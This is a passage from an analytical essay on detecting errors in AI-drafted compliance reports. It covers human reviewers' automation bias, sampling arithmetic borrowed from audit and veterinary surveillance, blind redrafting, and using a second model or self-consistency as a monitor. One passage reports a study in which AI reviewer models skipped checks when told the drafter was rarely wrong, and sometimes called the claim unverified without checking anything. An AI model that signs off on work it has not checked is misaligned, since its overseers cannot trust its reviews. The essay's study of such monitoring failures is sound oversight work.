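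## Does the person who signs the draft catch the error?

The invented institution still employs its 50 former authors, who now each sign 200 drafts instead of writing 200 reports. If they all check the drafts against their own reading of the rule, the institution regains some of the independence it lost when one model took over the drafting. In experiments, though, reviewers miss many of the errors in the drafts they approve.

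### What a signer has to do

If a draft counts the deadline from the ticket of 14 March instead of the contractor's discovery on 11 March, the signer can correct it only by opening the case file and finding the contractor's message, which the draft may not mention. The signer also has to know, from a source other than the draft or the guidance behind it, that a contractor's knowledge starts the deadline. Both steps take time. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, editing 10,000 incident reports a year would take 750 hours.

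Some rules treat the signature as the safeguard. In 2026 New York's court system published a model rule requiring anyone who files a document written with AI to "carefully review" it, and their signature certifies that they did. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how likely people are to catch its errors. A lawyer can look up an invented citation in a database, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent it leaves out. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. The wrong start date is partly an omission too, because the draft doesn't mention the earlier event that makes the date wrong.

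Someone who writes a report from the case file has to work out when the deadline starts, whereas someone who edits a finished draft only has to find its answer acceptable. No study seems to have directly compared the two ways of working for compliance documents. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A draft that never mentions the contractor could have a similar effect on a signer. But the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

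Sánchez favours having clinicians form their own view before they consult the system, though this still needs testing. At the invented institution, signers could write down the start date from the case file before opening the draft. This would preserve their separate readings of the rule but take up some of the time the model saves.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the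 20, and only one physician corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

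The recognition rate, *s*, is the probability that a reviewer notices the error when reading a document that contains one. In this experiment it was about one third. It might be higher in a clinic, where mistakes have consequences, or lower at the end of a long day. The experiment also had no group that replied without drafts, so it can't show how many physicians would have given the outdated vaccination advice anyway.

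These physicians could see the patient's message, and any of them would presumably recognise a diabetic emergency, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong advice affects specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested category for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. This table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair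 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advice was simulated and gave a category rather than text, so the percentages don't apply to someone who edits a report. The study also compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, rather than the same mammograms with and without a suggestion, so harder images could explain part of the drop. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40.

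Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of readings as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the results suggest that some reviewers can resist an AI's error. A compliance officer's experience would help in the same way only if it included the rule in question.

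Sánchez also describes a trial with written advice, in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent this effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced it.

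In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Managers who signed their colleagues' reports before the institution adopted the model were probably just as easy to mislead. But 50 people wrote those reports, and conflicting start dates between the reports could still have revealed a misreading.

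### Where editing works

In favour of human review, O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), shows that the physicians who signed the notes contributed only a small part of this reduction. Software turned their dictation into text, professional transcriptionists edited it, and the physicians then reviewed and signed the result.

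| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionists | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physicians signed | 17 (7.8%) |

The total fell by 121 notes, and the transcriptionists accounted for 106 of them. Their job was to correct the text, and they worked with the recording. The signing physicians then roughly halved what was left. That is still useful, and somewhat better than the rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment, but the physicians were reading their own dictation and already knew what the notes should say. An institution that replaces its authors with a model and keeps only the signature should expect a reduction closer to the physicians' than to the transcriptionists'.

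Some physicians seem to have barely read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists left blanks where words were inaudible, for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained them. Even careful readers miss errors. When Zhou and colleagues had two trained annotators mark errors in the same notes, each missed about a fifth of what the other found, mostly minor wording.

There is also evidence that clinicians correct the substance of AI drafts as well as their style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. They divided the changes into 713 units, each of which could fall into several categories. Of these units, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. One clinician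 changed a drug dose from "one pump" to 500 mg, and others weakened a diagnosis that the draft had stated too firmly.

These numbers can't show how often clinicians recognize errors. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they did not check whether the drafts or the final versions were correct. A mistake that every clinician overlooked would not appear in the data. The discharge notes that Song and colleagues studied do include one known error, an invented splint and dressing, which five of six physicians removed.

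### Errors that look right

One of the signed notes in Zhou and colleagues' sample contained "grown mass" instead of "groin mass", an error that is easy to spot because the phrase makes no sense. Another of their examples is harder to spot. A physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed, and the software dropped "as needed". What remained was a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician caught the error.

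A misread rule is even harder to catch. If a report correctly gives 14 March as the date the ticket opened but wrongly counts the deadline from it, the grammar will be fine and every date will match the case file. Only a signer who knows the rule can see the error. The signer will also have read dozens of reports in which the ticket date was the right one to count from.

This argument seems sound, but Biro and colleagues' results barely support it. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the misspelled drug name, an obvious slip, and at least 13 missed the outdated vaccination advice, the closest of the four errors to a misread rule. Fox and colleagues also note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which doesn't fit Williams's view that omissions are a distinct class of error. With only four errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.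 Still, the results suggest that inattentive readers can miss errors of every kind, including those that any competent reader could correct.

### Reviewers who overrate the drafter

People who expect few errors have less reason to look for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested what happens when that expectation is wrong, but the reviewers were copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The results are therefore not direct evidence about people, though they apply to institutions that have one model check another's drafts.

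Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures from three companies' financial reports and could look up the originals. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Of the 40 drafts, 12 (30%) contained a wrong figure. Reviewers that were given this error rate corrected all 12. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews involved no lookups, and 9 of the 12 wrong figures reached the client. These reviewers were no worse at judging what they saw, since they corrected the figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

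A warning made little difference. Lijo told another group to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but did not check anything.

In Lijo's prompt, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and an error counts as 600 minutes lost, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. If the invented institution's model misreads the deadline rule, it gets all 400 contractor reports wrong, which is 4% of the institution's 10,000 reports. A reviewer who used the same figures and knew this average exactly would check nothing. To avoid this, the reviewer would need the error rate for contractor cases alone, which nobody can calculate before discovering the misreading.

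### Independent misses and shared misses

Lijo's theoretical model of checking assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. If finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ). With a κ of 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes and 95% in 15. But a signer who believes that the ticket starts the deadline can study the file all day and still approve the wrong date. If *k* is the probability that the signer knows the correct rule, a simple extension is

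$$s = k\,(1-e^{-V/\kappa})$$

More time raises *s* only as far as *k*. It also matters whether the signers who don't know the rule are a few individuals or the entire staff. Suppose that the model has misread the rule in all 400 contractor reports, that each of the 50 people signs 8 of them, and that the average recognition rate is one third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment. That rate could come about in different ways:

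| Why signers miss the error | Average number corrected | Chance that nobody corrects any |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the rule but overlooks two wrong dates in three | 133 | practically none |
| Each signer has a one-in-three chance of knowing the rule, and those who know it correct every date | 133 | practically none |
| Everyone learned the rule from one guide, which has a one-in-three chance of being right | 133 | 67% |

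In the first two cases, about 267 wrong reports still go out, but some signers will almost certainly find the error. This happened in the study by Biro and colleagues, where at least one physician caught each of the four errors. A correction helps with the other reports only if the signer tells someone, because changing the date in one draft fixes only one of the 400 reports.

In the third case, the signers correct either everything or nothing. A test with planted typos would not reveal this, because staff who are excellent at finding typos could still share a false belief about the deadline. Biro and colleagues did not give their physicians wrong guidance beforehand, and no other experiment seems to have done so with people who review a model's drafts.

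The guide may also have caused the error in the draft, if the institution put the same text into the model's prompt or rule library. Then 50 conscientious people will compare the draft with that guide and sign it, and none of them will recognize the error, however much time they have. If ten of them had learned the rule from the regulation itself and caught a third of the wrong dates they saw, those ten would correct about 27 of their 80 contractor reports.

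## How many documents must be sampled to find a shared error?

An institution that can't rely on its signers can ask someone to re-read a sample of the filed reports more carefully. The sample must be large to estimate what share of all the reports is wrong, but it can be far smaller if the institution only wants to know whether a misreading exists, because one wrong report can reveal it. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives separate formulas for these two tasks.

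Suppose the invented institution's drafting model applies the deadline rule incorrectly, so that 400 of the 10,000 reports (4%) have the wrong start date. A random sample of 75 reports will contain three of them on average. That is enough to make a competent reader suspicious, but three errors in 75 reports are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 0.8% and 11%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would require reading about 1,290 reports.

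### The chance of finding one

Vets face the same problem when they want to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection. They test some of the animals, find nothing, and need to know how likely they were to find the infection if it was there. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art … for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the standard formula, which works equally well for documents. Let *q* be the share of documents with the error, *s* the recognition rate and *n* the number of documents in the sample. A randomly chosen document contains the error and the reviewer notices it with probability *qs*. The chance that this fails to happen *n* times in a row is (1 − *qs*)ⁿ, so

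$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1-(1-qs)^n$$

If the reviewer always recognises the error, a sample of 75 reports has about a 95% chance of revealing the model's misreading. If instead 50 people wrote the reports and five of them misread the rule, only 40 reports (0.4%) would be wrong, and the same sample would have a 26% chance of revealing the problem. The shared error is easier to find because it affects ten times as many reports.

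This advantage disappears if the reviewer doesn't recognise the error. With a recognition rate of one third, as in the experiment with primary care physicians, the institution must sample about 224 reports for a 95% chance of catching the error, if the reviewer's misses are independent of each other.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets usually make this assumption because they investigate every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. An institution can do the same by checking each suspected error against the regulation, but it first has to decide what counts as an error. If the reviewer checks only whether the start date matches the ticket, every wrong contractor report will pass.

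### Choosing reports by likely trigger

Most reports in a random sample cover incidents that employees noticed, where both readings of the rule give the same date. If someone suspects that contractor cases are a problem, the reviewer can read only those. All of them contain the error, so *q* is 1, and reading eight reports gives a 96% chance of finding it even if *s* is one third. Vets call this risk-based sampling, and auditors call it stratification. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, dividing items into similar groups may reduce the required sample size.

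The reviewer first has to know which cases involve a contractor. The drafts may not show this, because a model that counts from the ticket may never mention who noticed the incident. The PCAOB standard notes that an auditor can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones, but might find them by looking at later payments. The institution could likewise start from contractors' emails and look up the corresponding reports. This would also uncover incidents for which nobody filed a report.

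Plausible triggers include recently changed rules, cases that fall under an older version of a rule, and forms that lack a relevant field. Checking eight reports for each of 30 suspected triggers means reading 240 in total, slightly more than the 224 in the random sample. If one of these triggers does cause a misreading, this method has a 96% chance of finding it, however rare the trigger is, as long as there are eight cases to read.

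This doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of. Suppose the model also gets the date wrong when an incident comes to light in an overseas office where it is already the next day, and that this affects 10 of the 10,000 reports. The formula above slightly overstates the sample needed, because it allows the reviewer to draw the same report twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, which deals with screening shipments of animals such as salamanders, uses the exact version. If *d* of *N* reports are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding none is

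$$\binom{N-d}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

For a 95% chance of finding one of the ten, the reviewer has to read about 2,590 reports. At 4.5 minutes each, the time clinicians took to edit a draft note in simulations, this would take 194 hours. The table shows how many reports give a 95% chance in each situation:

| Reports with the error | Sample drawn from | Needed if *s* = 1 | Needed if *s* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
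| 400, drafted by the model | All 10,000 reports | 74 | 224 |
| 40, written by five authors | All 10,000 reports | 748 | 2,246 |
| 400, drafted by the model | The 400 contractor reports | 1 | 8 |
| 10, with an unsuspected trigger | All 10,000 reports | 2,588 | about 7,770 |

Only the last row uses the exact formula, which would lower the other figures by less than 4%.

Few institutions would read a quarter of their reports to find ten errors, so any realistic sampling programme will miss some rare misreadings. A sensible reviewer would probably spend most of the reading time on documents that contain suspected triggers and the rest on a random sample, in case the list of triggers omits a common one.

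### Who reads the sample

The figures for a recognition rate of one third assume that the reviewer knows the rule but sometimes overlooks a wrong date. A reviewer who believes that the ticket starts the deadline will approve every report. If one person reads the whole sample and has a one-in-three chance of knowing the rule, the chance of finding the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[1-(1-q)^n]$$

This is 32% for 75 reports and can't exceed one third, even if the person reads all 10,000.

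Auditors call this kind of failure nonsampling risk, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish text of the international sampling standard, gives misinterpreted evidence and unrecognised errors as examples. The PCAOB standard, as worded until an amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026, says good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible. This seems too optimistic for a shared misreading, since a supervisor who learned the rule from the same guide as the reviewer would approve the reviewer's work.

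The signers have already read all 400 contractor reports. If the model had applied the rule wrongly in every report, signers who knew the rule and caught one wrong date in three would have corrected about 133. If they corrected none, either the model applied the rule correctly or the signers misunderstand it in the same way. A reader with the signers' training couldn't distinguish these cases, so the sample should go to someone who learned the rule from the regulation itself.

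Adding readers can help much more than adding reports. If one person with a one-in-three chance of knowing the rule reads eight contractor reports, the chance of finding the error is 33%. If eight such people read one report each, the chance is 96% if they learned the rule separately, but still 33% if they all learned it from one guide.

### What a clean sample proves

If a reader who recognises every error finds none in a random sample of *n* reports, the institution can be 95% confident that *q*, the share of all reports with an error, is below about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and it follows from the detection formula, which gives only about a 5% chance of an error-free sample when *q* is 3/*n*. After 75 reports without an error, as many as 4% of all reports could still be wrong, which is enough to include all 400 contractor reports. After 300, the limit is 1%, or 100 reports.

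If the reader catches only a third of the errors, the limit is three times as high. Finding no errors in a sample of 75 is then compatible with 1,200 wrong reports.

Correlation between the errors doesn't weaken this result, because the randomness comes from the choice of reports. But the reviewer has to choose the reports individually from the whole file. Suppose the institution has 50 offices with 200 reports each, and all the contractor cases come from ten of the offices. A reviewer who picks one office at random and reads 75 of its reports has a 20% chance of finding the error, compared with 95% for 75 reports chosen from the whole file. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the example of surveyors who visit villages of 75 households to ask about cooking stoves. With a correlation of 0.2 between households in the same village, they need about 16 times as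 many households as they would if they chose households individually.

The rule of three applies only to the file that the reviewer sampled, so it can't be used to predict how the drafting model will interpret the next compliance rule.

Nor does it give the probability that the file is free of the misreading. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on surveillance for a disease of deer, describes a sample without cases as giving a 95% probability that the disease, if present, is below the limit. Strictly speaking, such a probability also depends on how likely the disease was before anyone took the sample. With the invented 10% chance that the model misreads the deadline rule, 75 clean random reports change the probability as follows:

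| Reader of the 75 reports | Chance that the model has misread the rule |
|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 0.5% |
| Knows the rule but overlooks two errors in three | 3.9% |
| Has a one-in-three chance of knowing the rule | 7.0% |

In the last case, the clean sample is hardly reassuring. The starting figure of 10% is also uncertain. Meletis and colleagues say that the chance of an infection entering a clean area is almost impossible to estimate from data because there are too few similar cases, so analysts have to rely on judgment. An institution with a new drafting model has much the same problem, so its starting figure also has to rely on judgment.

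Under audit standards, auditors often judge instead whether the error rate is tolerable. In an example from the PCAOB standard, an auditor who will accept a 5% rate of departures from a procedure finds none in 60 items, and may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If the rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures 4.6% of the time. The invented institution's error rate is 4%, so an auditor could correctly find it tolerable even though every contractor report is wrong. To avoid this, the auditor would have to set a separate tolerable rate for contractor cases.

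### After the first hit

Suppose a reviewer finds a report that counts time from the ticket of 14 March, although a contractor noticed the incident on 11 March. The error might be a slip or a misreading. IAASA requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error in a sample, and under the PCAOB standard they should consider whether it came from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions. Both standards are about financial audits, but the institution needs to make the same distinction.

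An institution that finds an error in one contractor report can usually tell whether it is an isolated slip or a shared error by reading a few more reports. If slips occur independently in 1% of reports, the chance that the next two both contain one is one in 10,000. If the model has misread the rule, both will almost certainly be wrong.

The next step is to find what the wrong reports have in common. According to IAASA, errors may share a type of transaction, a location or a period of time, and the auditor may then decide to identify and test every item with that feature. This is optional under the standard, but it should be routine when one model drafts everything, because a feature that triggers an error once will probably do so again. Reading all 400 contractor reports would take about 30 hours at 4.5 minutes each, and the recognition rate should be well above one third because the reader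 now knows what to look for.

The first feature someone identifies may be too narrow. A reviewer who reads only contractor reports can't tell whether the model always counts from the ticket or only ignores what contractors know. To find out, the reviewer has to look for reports on incidents that an employee noticed days before the ticket was opened. If those reports are wrong too, the feature to search for is any delay between discovery and ticket. The reviewer can then draw a new random sample from the other 9,600 reports. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, at most about 1% of the 9,600, or 96 reports, are likely to contain one.

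Auditors normally project the errors in a sample onto all the items they sampled from. In the PCAOB standard's example, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 in overstatements, and projects a total of $60,000. By the same method, three wrong dates in a sample of 75 reports give an estimate of 400, which happens to be right. But another random sample might contain one wrong date, for an estimate of 133, or six, for an estimate of 800. Projection also treats the errors as evenly spread, which would put 16 in contractor reports and 384 in reports on incidents that employees noticed, when all 400 are in contractor reports.

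Sampling only contractor reports would instead overstate the errors if the result were projected onto the whole file. If all eight are wrong, all 10,000 reports would appear to be wrong. IAASA therefore allows auditors to project results only onto the group they sampled. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors add the errors from any items they examined in full to the projection for the rest. The institution would then count the contractor errors directly and project only the errors it finds elsewhere.

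IAASA accepts that an error is a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, when further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the remaining items. A manager who finds a first wrong contractor report would therefore need to check others before dismissing it, and reading a few more would reveal a systematic misreading.

Software can also find possible errors, for example by comparing each report's start date with the earliest date in the case file. If it flagged 900 reports, a busy reviewer might prefer to ignore the list and read a random sample of 75. According to the *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, some audit regulators think the board's own guidance could be read as letting auditors do this when many items are flagged. The regulators object that auditors cannot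 "unsee" what the software has shown them. The objection is even stronger for shared errors, because a list of 900 flagged reports may reveal a trigger that a sample of 75 would miss.

The reviewer should also finish the planned sample after finding the first error. The most common misreading will usually turn up first, and a reviewer who stops there may miss rarer ones.

### Sampling after a change

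A clean sample soon goes out of date, because a new model, prompt or rule library can introduce a misreading, and so can a change in the law, even if the system stays the same. Meletis and colleagues note that when vets test less often, an infection can spread for longer before they find it.

Suppose an update on 1 July introduces the misreading, and 200 reports are wrong by the end of the year. A reviewer who read all 75 reports in June has no chance of finding the error. A reviewer who draws the 75 reports from the whole year, as the PCAOB standard recommends, has a 78% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 95% if the reviewer draws a fresh sample of 75 from the reports written after the update.

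Sampling by trigger is faster still. The institution handles about eight contractor cases a week, so a reviewer who reads all of them in the first week after an update has about a 95% chance of finding the misreading before more than about eight reports are wrong, even with a recognition rate of one third. A reviewer who instead reads 75 random reports spread over each year and recognises every error will take an average of four months to find one, by which time 133 reports will be wrong. With a recognition rate of one third, the average is a year.

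After the prompt is corrected, the reviewer should also draw a fresh sample and check more than the start dates, because added instructions caused new format errors in Bücheler and colleagues' battery experiment.

Audit standards are only beginning to address software that changes in this way. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and responses to risk, but not to the standard on sampling. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation on the proposals, includes a question about how new technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. Auditors have traditionally tested such controls on only a few items because ordinary software does the same thing every time. A drafting model may well misread the rule in every contractor case, so a few items can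 be enough to expose the error. But the result may no longer hold after the model's next update.

### Blind redrafting

Another way to check the model is to have people redo a few cases without seeing its drafts. They don't need to write whole reports. For the deadline rule, they can work out the start date from the case file and the regulation, then write down the date and the reason for it. Someone else then compares their dates with the model's.

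The main advantage of blind redrafting is that nobody has to notice a mistake in a plausible text. If a person writes 11 March where the model wrote 14 March, the difference is obvious. Nobody seems to have tested blind redrafting on compliance documents. The nearest evidence is the breast-screening experiment, in which readers working without the AI's prompts found many more of the cancers it had missed.

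Blind redrafting could require very few cases. Suppose each person makes no slips but has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, the same chance as the invented institution's authors. If the model has misread the rule, one person who redrafts one contractor case has a 90% chance of exposing the error, and two people who learned the rule separately have a 99% chance. If the rule is so badly worded that 42% of people misread it, it takes four people to reach a 97% chance. Giving one person more contractor cases adds little, because someone who misreads the rule in one case will probably misread it in the next.

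The cases still have to include the trigger, a contractor, which is present in only one in 25 of the institution's cases. An employee who has signed hundreds of the model's drafts may have picked up its reading of the rule, and would then reproduce the wrong date even without seeing the draft for that case. New employees or staff from another department may be better suited, if they know enough to read the regulation.

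When the dates differ, the person may be wrong. Someone has to check the regulation before changing the prompt, or the institution could replace a correct reading with one employee's mistake and repeat it in every later report.

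## Can a second model find what the first misread?

A second model can check all 10,000 of the invented institution's reports, while a human reviewer reads perhaps 75. The number of misreadings the second model finds depends mainly on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Models from different companies share many more errors than independent readers would. Models that check drafts are also much better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one.

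### Asking the same model again

The simplest check uses only the drafting model. The institution asks it the same question ten times and looks at how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation by meaning instead of wording. Software sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

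$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

If six of the ten answers count the deadline from 11 March and four count it from 14 March, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten count it from 14 March, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. High entropy is a sign that the model is guessing.

The method fails on self-consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues asked models each question once in their most predictable setting and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. They measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a coin toss.

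Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered a set of science questions. Across four models and two sets of questions, the score for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when every answer has the same meaning, so no correct answer can have lower entropy than a self-consistent error.

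Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. When Tan and colleagues asked Llama whether its own answer was true, the detection score was 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity dropped from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were the kind that repeating the question can't reveal. These models date from 2024, but the experiment in which reasoning made a model's remaining errors more alike suggests the same trend.

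Rewording the question may not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a course exercise in which graduate students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 difficult science questions, 50 times each, using prompts they had written themselves. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, although usually only two or three students tried each one.

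Rearranging the input exposed some of this false confidence. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 settled on the same answer in every order for only 56%. An institution could shuffle the documents in a case file before asking again. Shuffling might reveal that the model picks whichever date comes first, but a model that treats the ticket as the start of the deadline would give the ticket date in any order.

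### Three ways to use a second model

In a cross-model comparison, an institution gives a second, different model the same source or draft and examines where the two models disagree. In independent redrafting, the second model works out the answer from the case file without seeing the draft, and software compares the two answers. In judging, the second model reads the draft alongside the case file and flags problems. The institution can also measure the probability the second model assigns to the draft's words, without having it write anything.

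The last method relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call their measure cross-model perplexity. If the first model's answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives token *t* the probability *p*_t, then

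$$\text{CMP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Suppose the draft gives the start date as "14 March". The second model, having read the contractor's message, assigns a probability of 2% to "14" and 98% to "March", so the perplexity of the date is about 7. If it had assigned 90% to "14", the perplexity would be about 1.06.

One improbable number barely changes the average over a whole report. If a report has 200 tokens and the second model gives every token except the wrong date a probability of 90%, the date raises the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.13. An institution would therefore have to score the date separately. Gorbett and Jana's results support this, since on mathematics problems the final answer alone was almost as useful as the full working for deciding which problems to pass to the second model.

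They also compared this measure with simple versions of the other two methods. The table gives average detection scores for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first. The last column is for semantic entropy, which uses only the first model.

| Test | Second model answers separately | Second model judges the answer | Second model's perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
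| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Separate answers did best, or nearly best, on every test. This favours independent redrafting, as expected when the second model is the better one. The scores in the judging column are probably lower than current judges would get, because these models were small and were scored only on their probability of replying "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

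Across all 15 model pairs on MMLU, including those of similar accuracy, cross-model perplexity scored 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On these questions, a second model of the same size from another company worked as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA with a source text, a stronger second model helped. But when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost exactly as accurate, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had the same gaps in knowledge. They didn't test a second model weaker than the first.

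Perplexity also penalises unusual wording. If an institution's template uses phrases that the second model would never choose, correct reports will look suspicious.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sample several answers from each model and score how similar every pair of answers is in meaning. Their measure adds two components. The first is how much the first model's answers differ from each other, and the second is how much more they differ from other models' answers. The sum is the average difference between the first model's answers and the other models'. If the drafting model always gives 14 March and the other models give 11 March, the first component is zero but the second is large.

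With the same total number of samples, the combined score did better on average than repetition alone in all ten tasks. It raised the detection score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o on short factual questions, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than chance. The second component was particularly useful where repetition fails. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal variation, wrong answers differed from other models' answers significantly more than right ones did.

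The method did worst on summaries, because two good summaries of one article can differ a great deal. Incident narratives have the same problem. An institution would probably do better to have each model fill in a few fields, such as the start date, the event that triggered the deadline and the rule that applies, and then compare the answers.

### How often does the second model make the same mistake?

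Kim and colleagues also examined a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. On the smaller leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, against a third by chance.

Models sold under different brand names may be nearly the same. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An institution that buys its drafting and checking models from different suppliers could unknowingly be using nearly the same model for both tasks.

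Tan and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They conclude that such errors rarely overlap between models.

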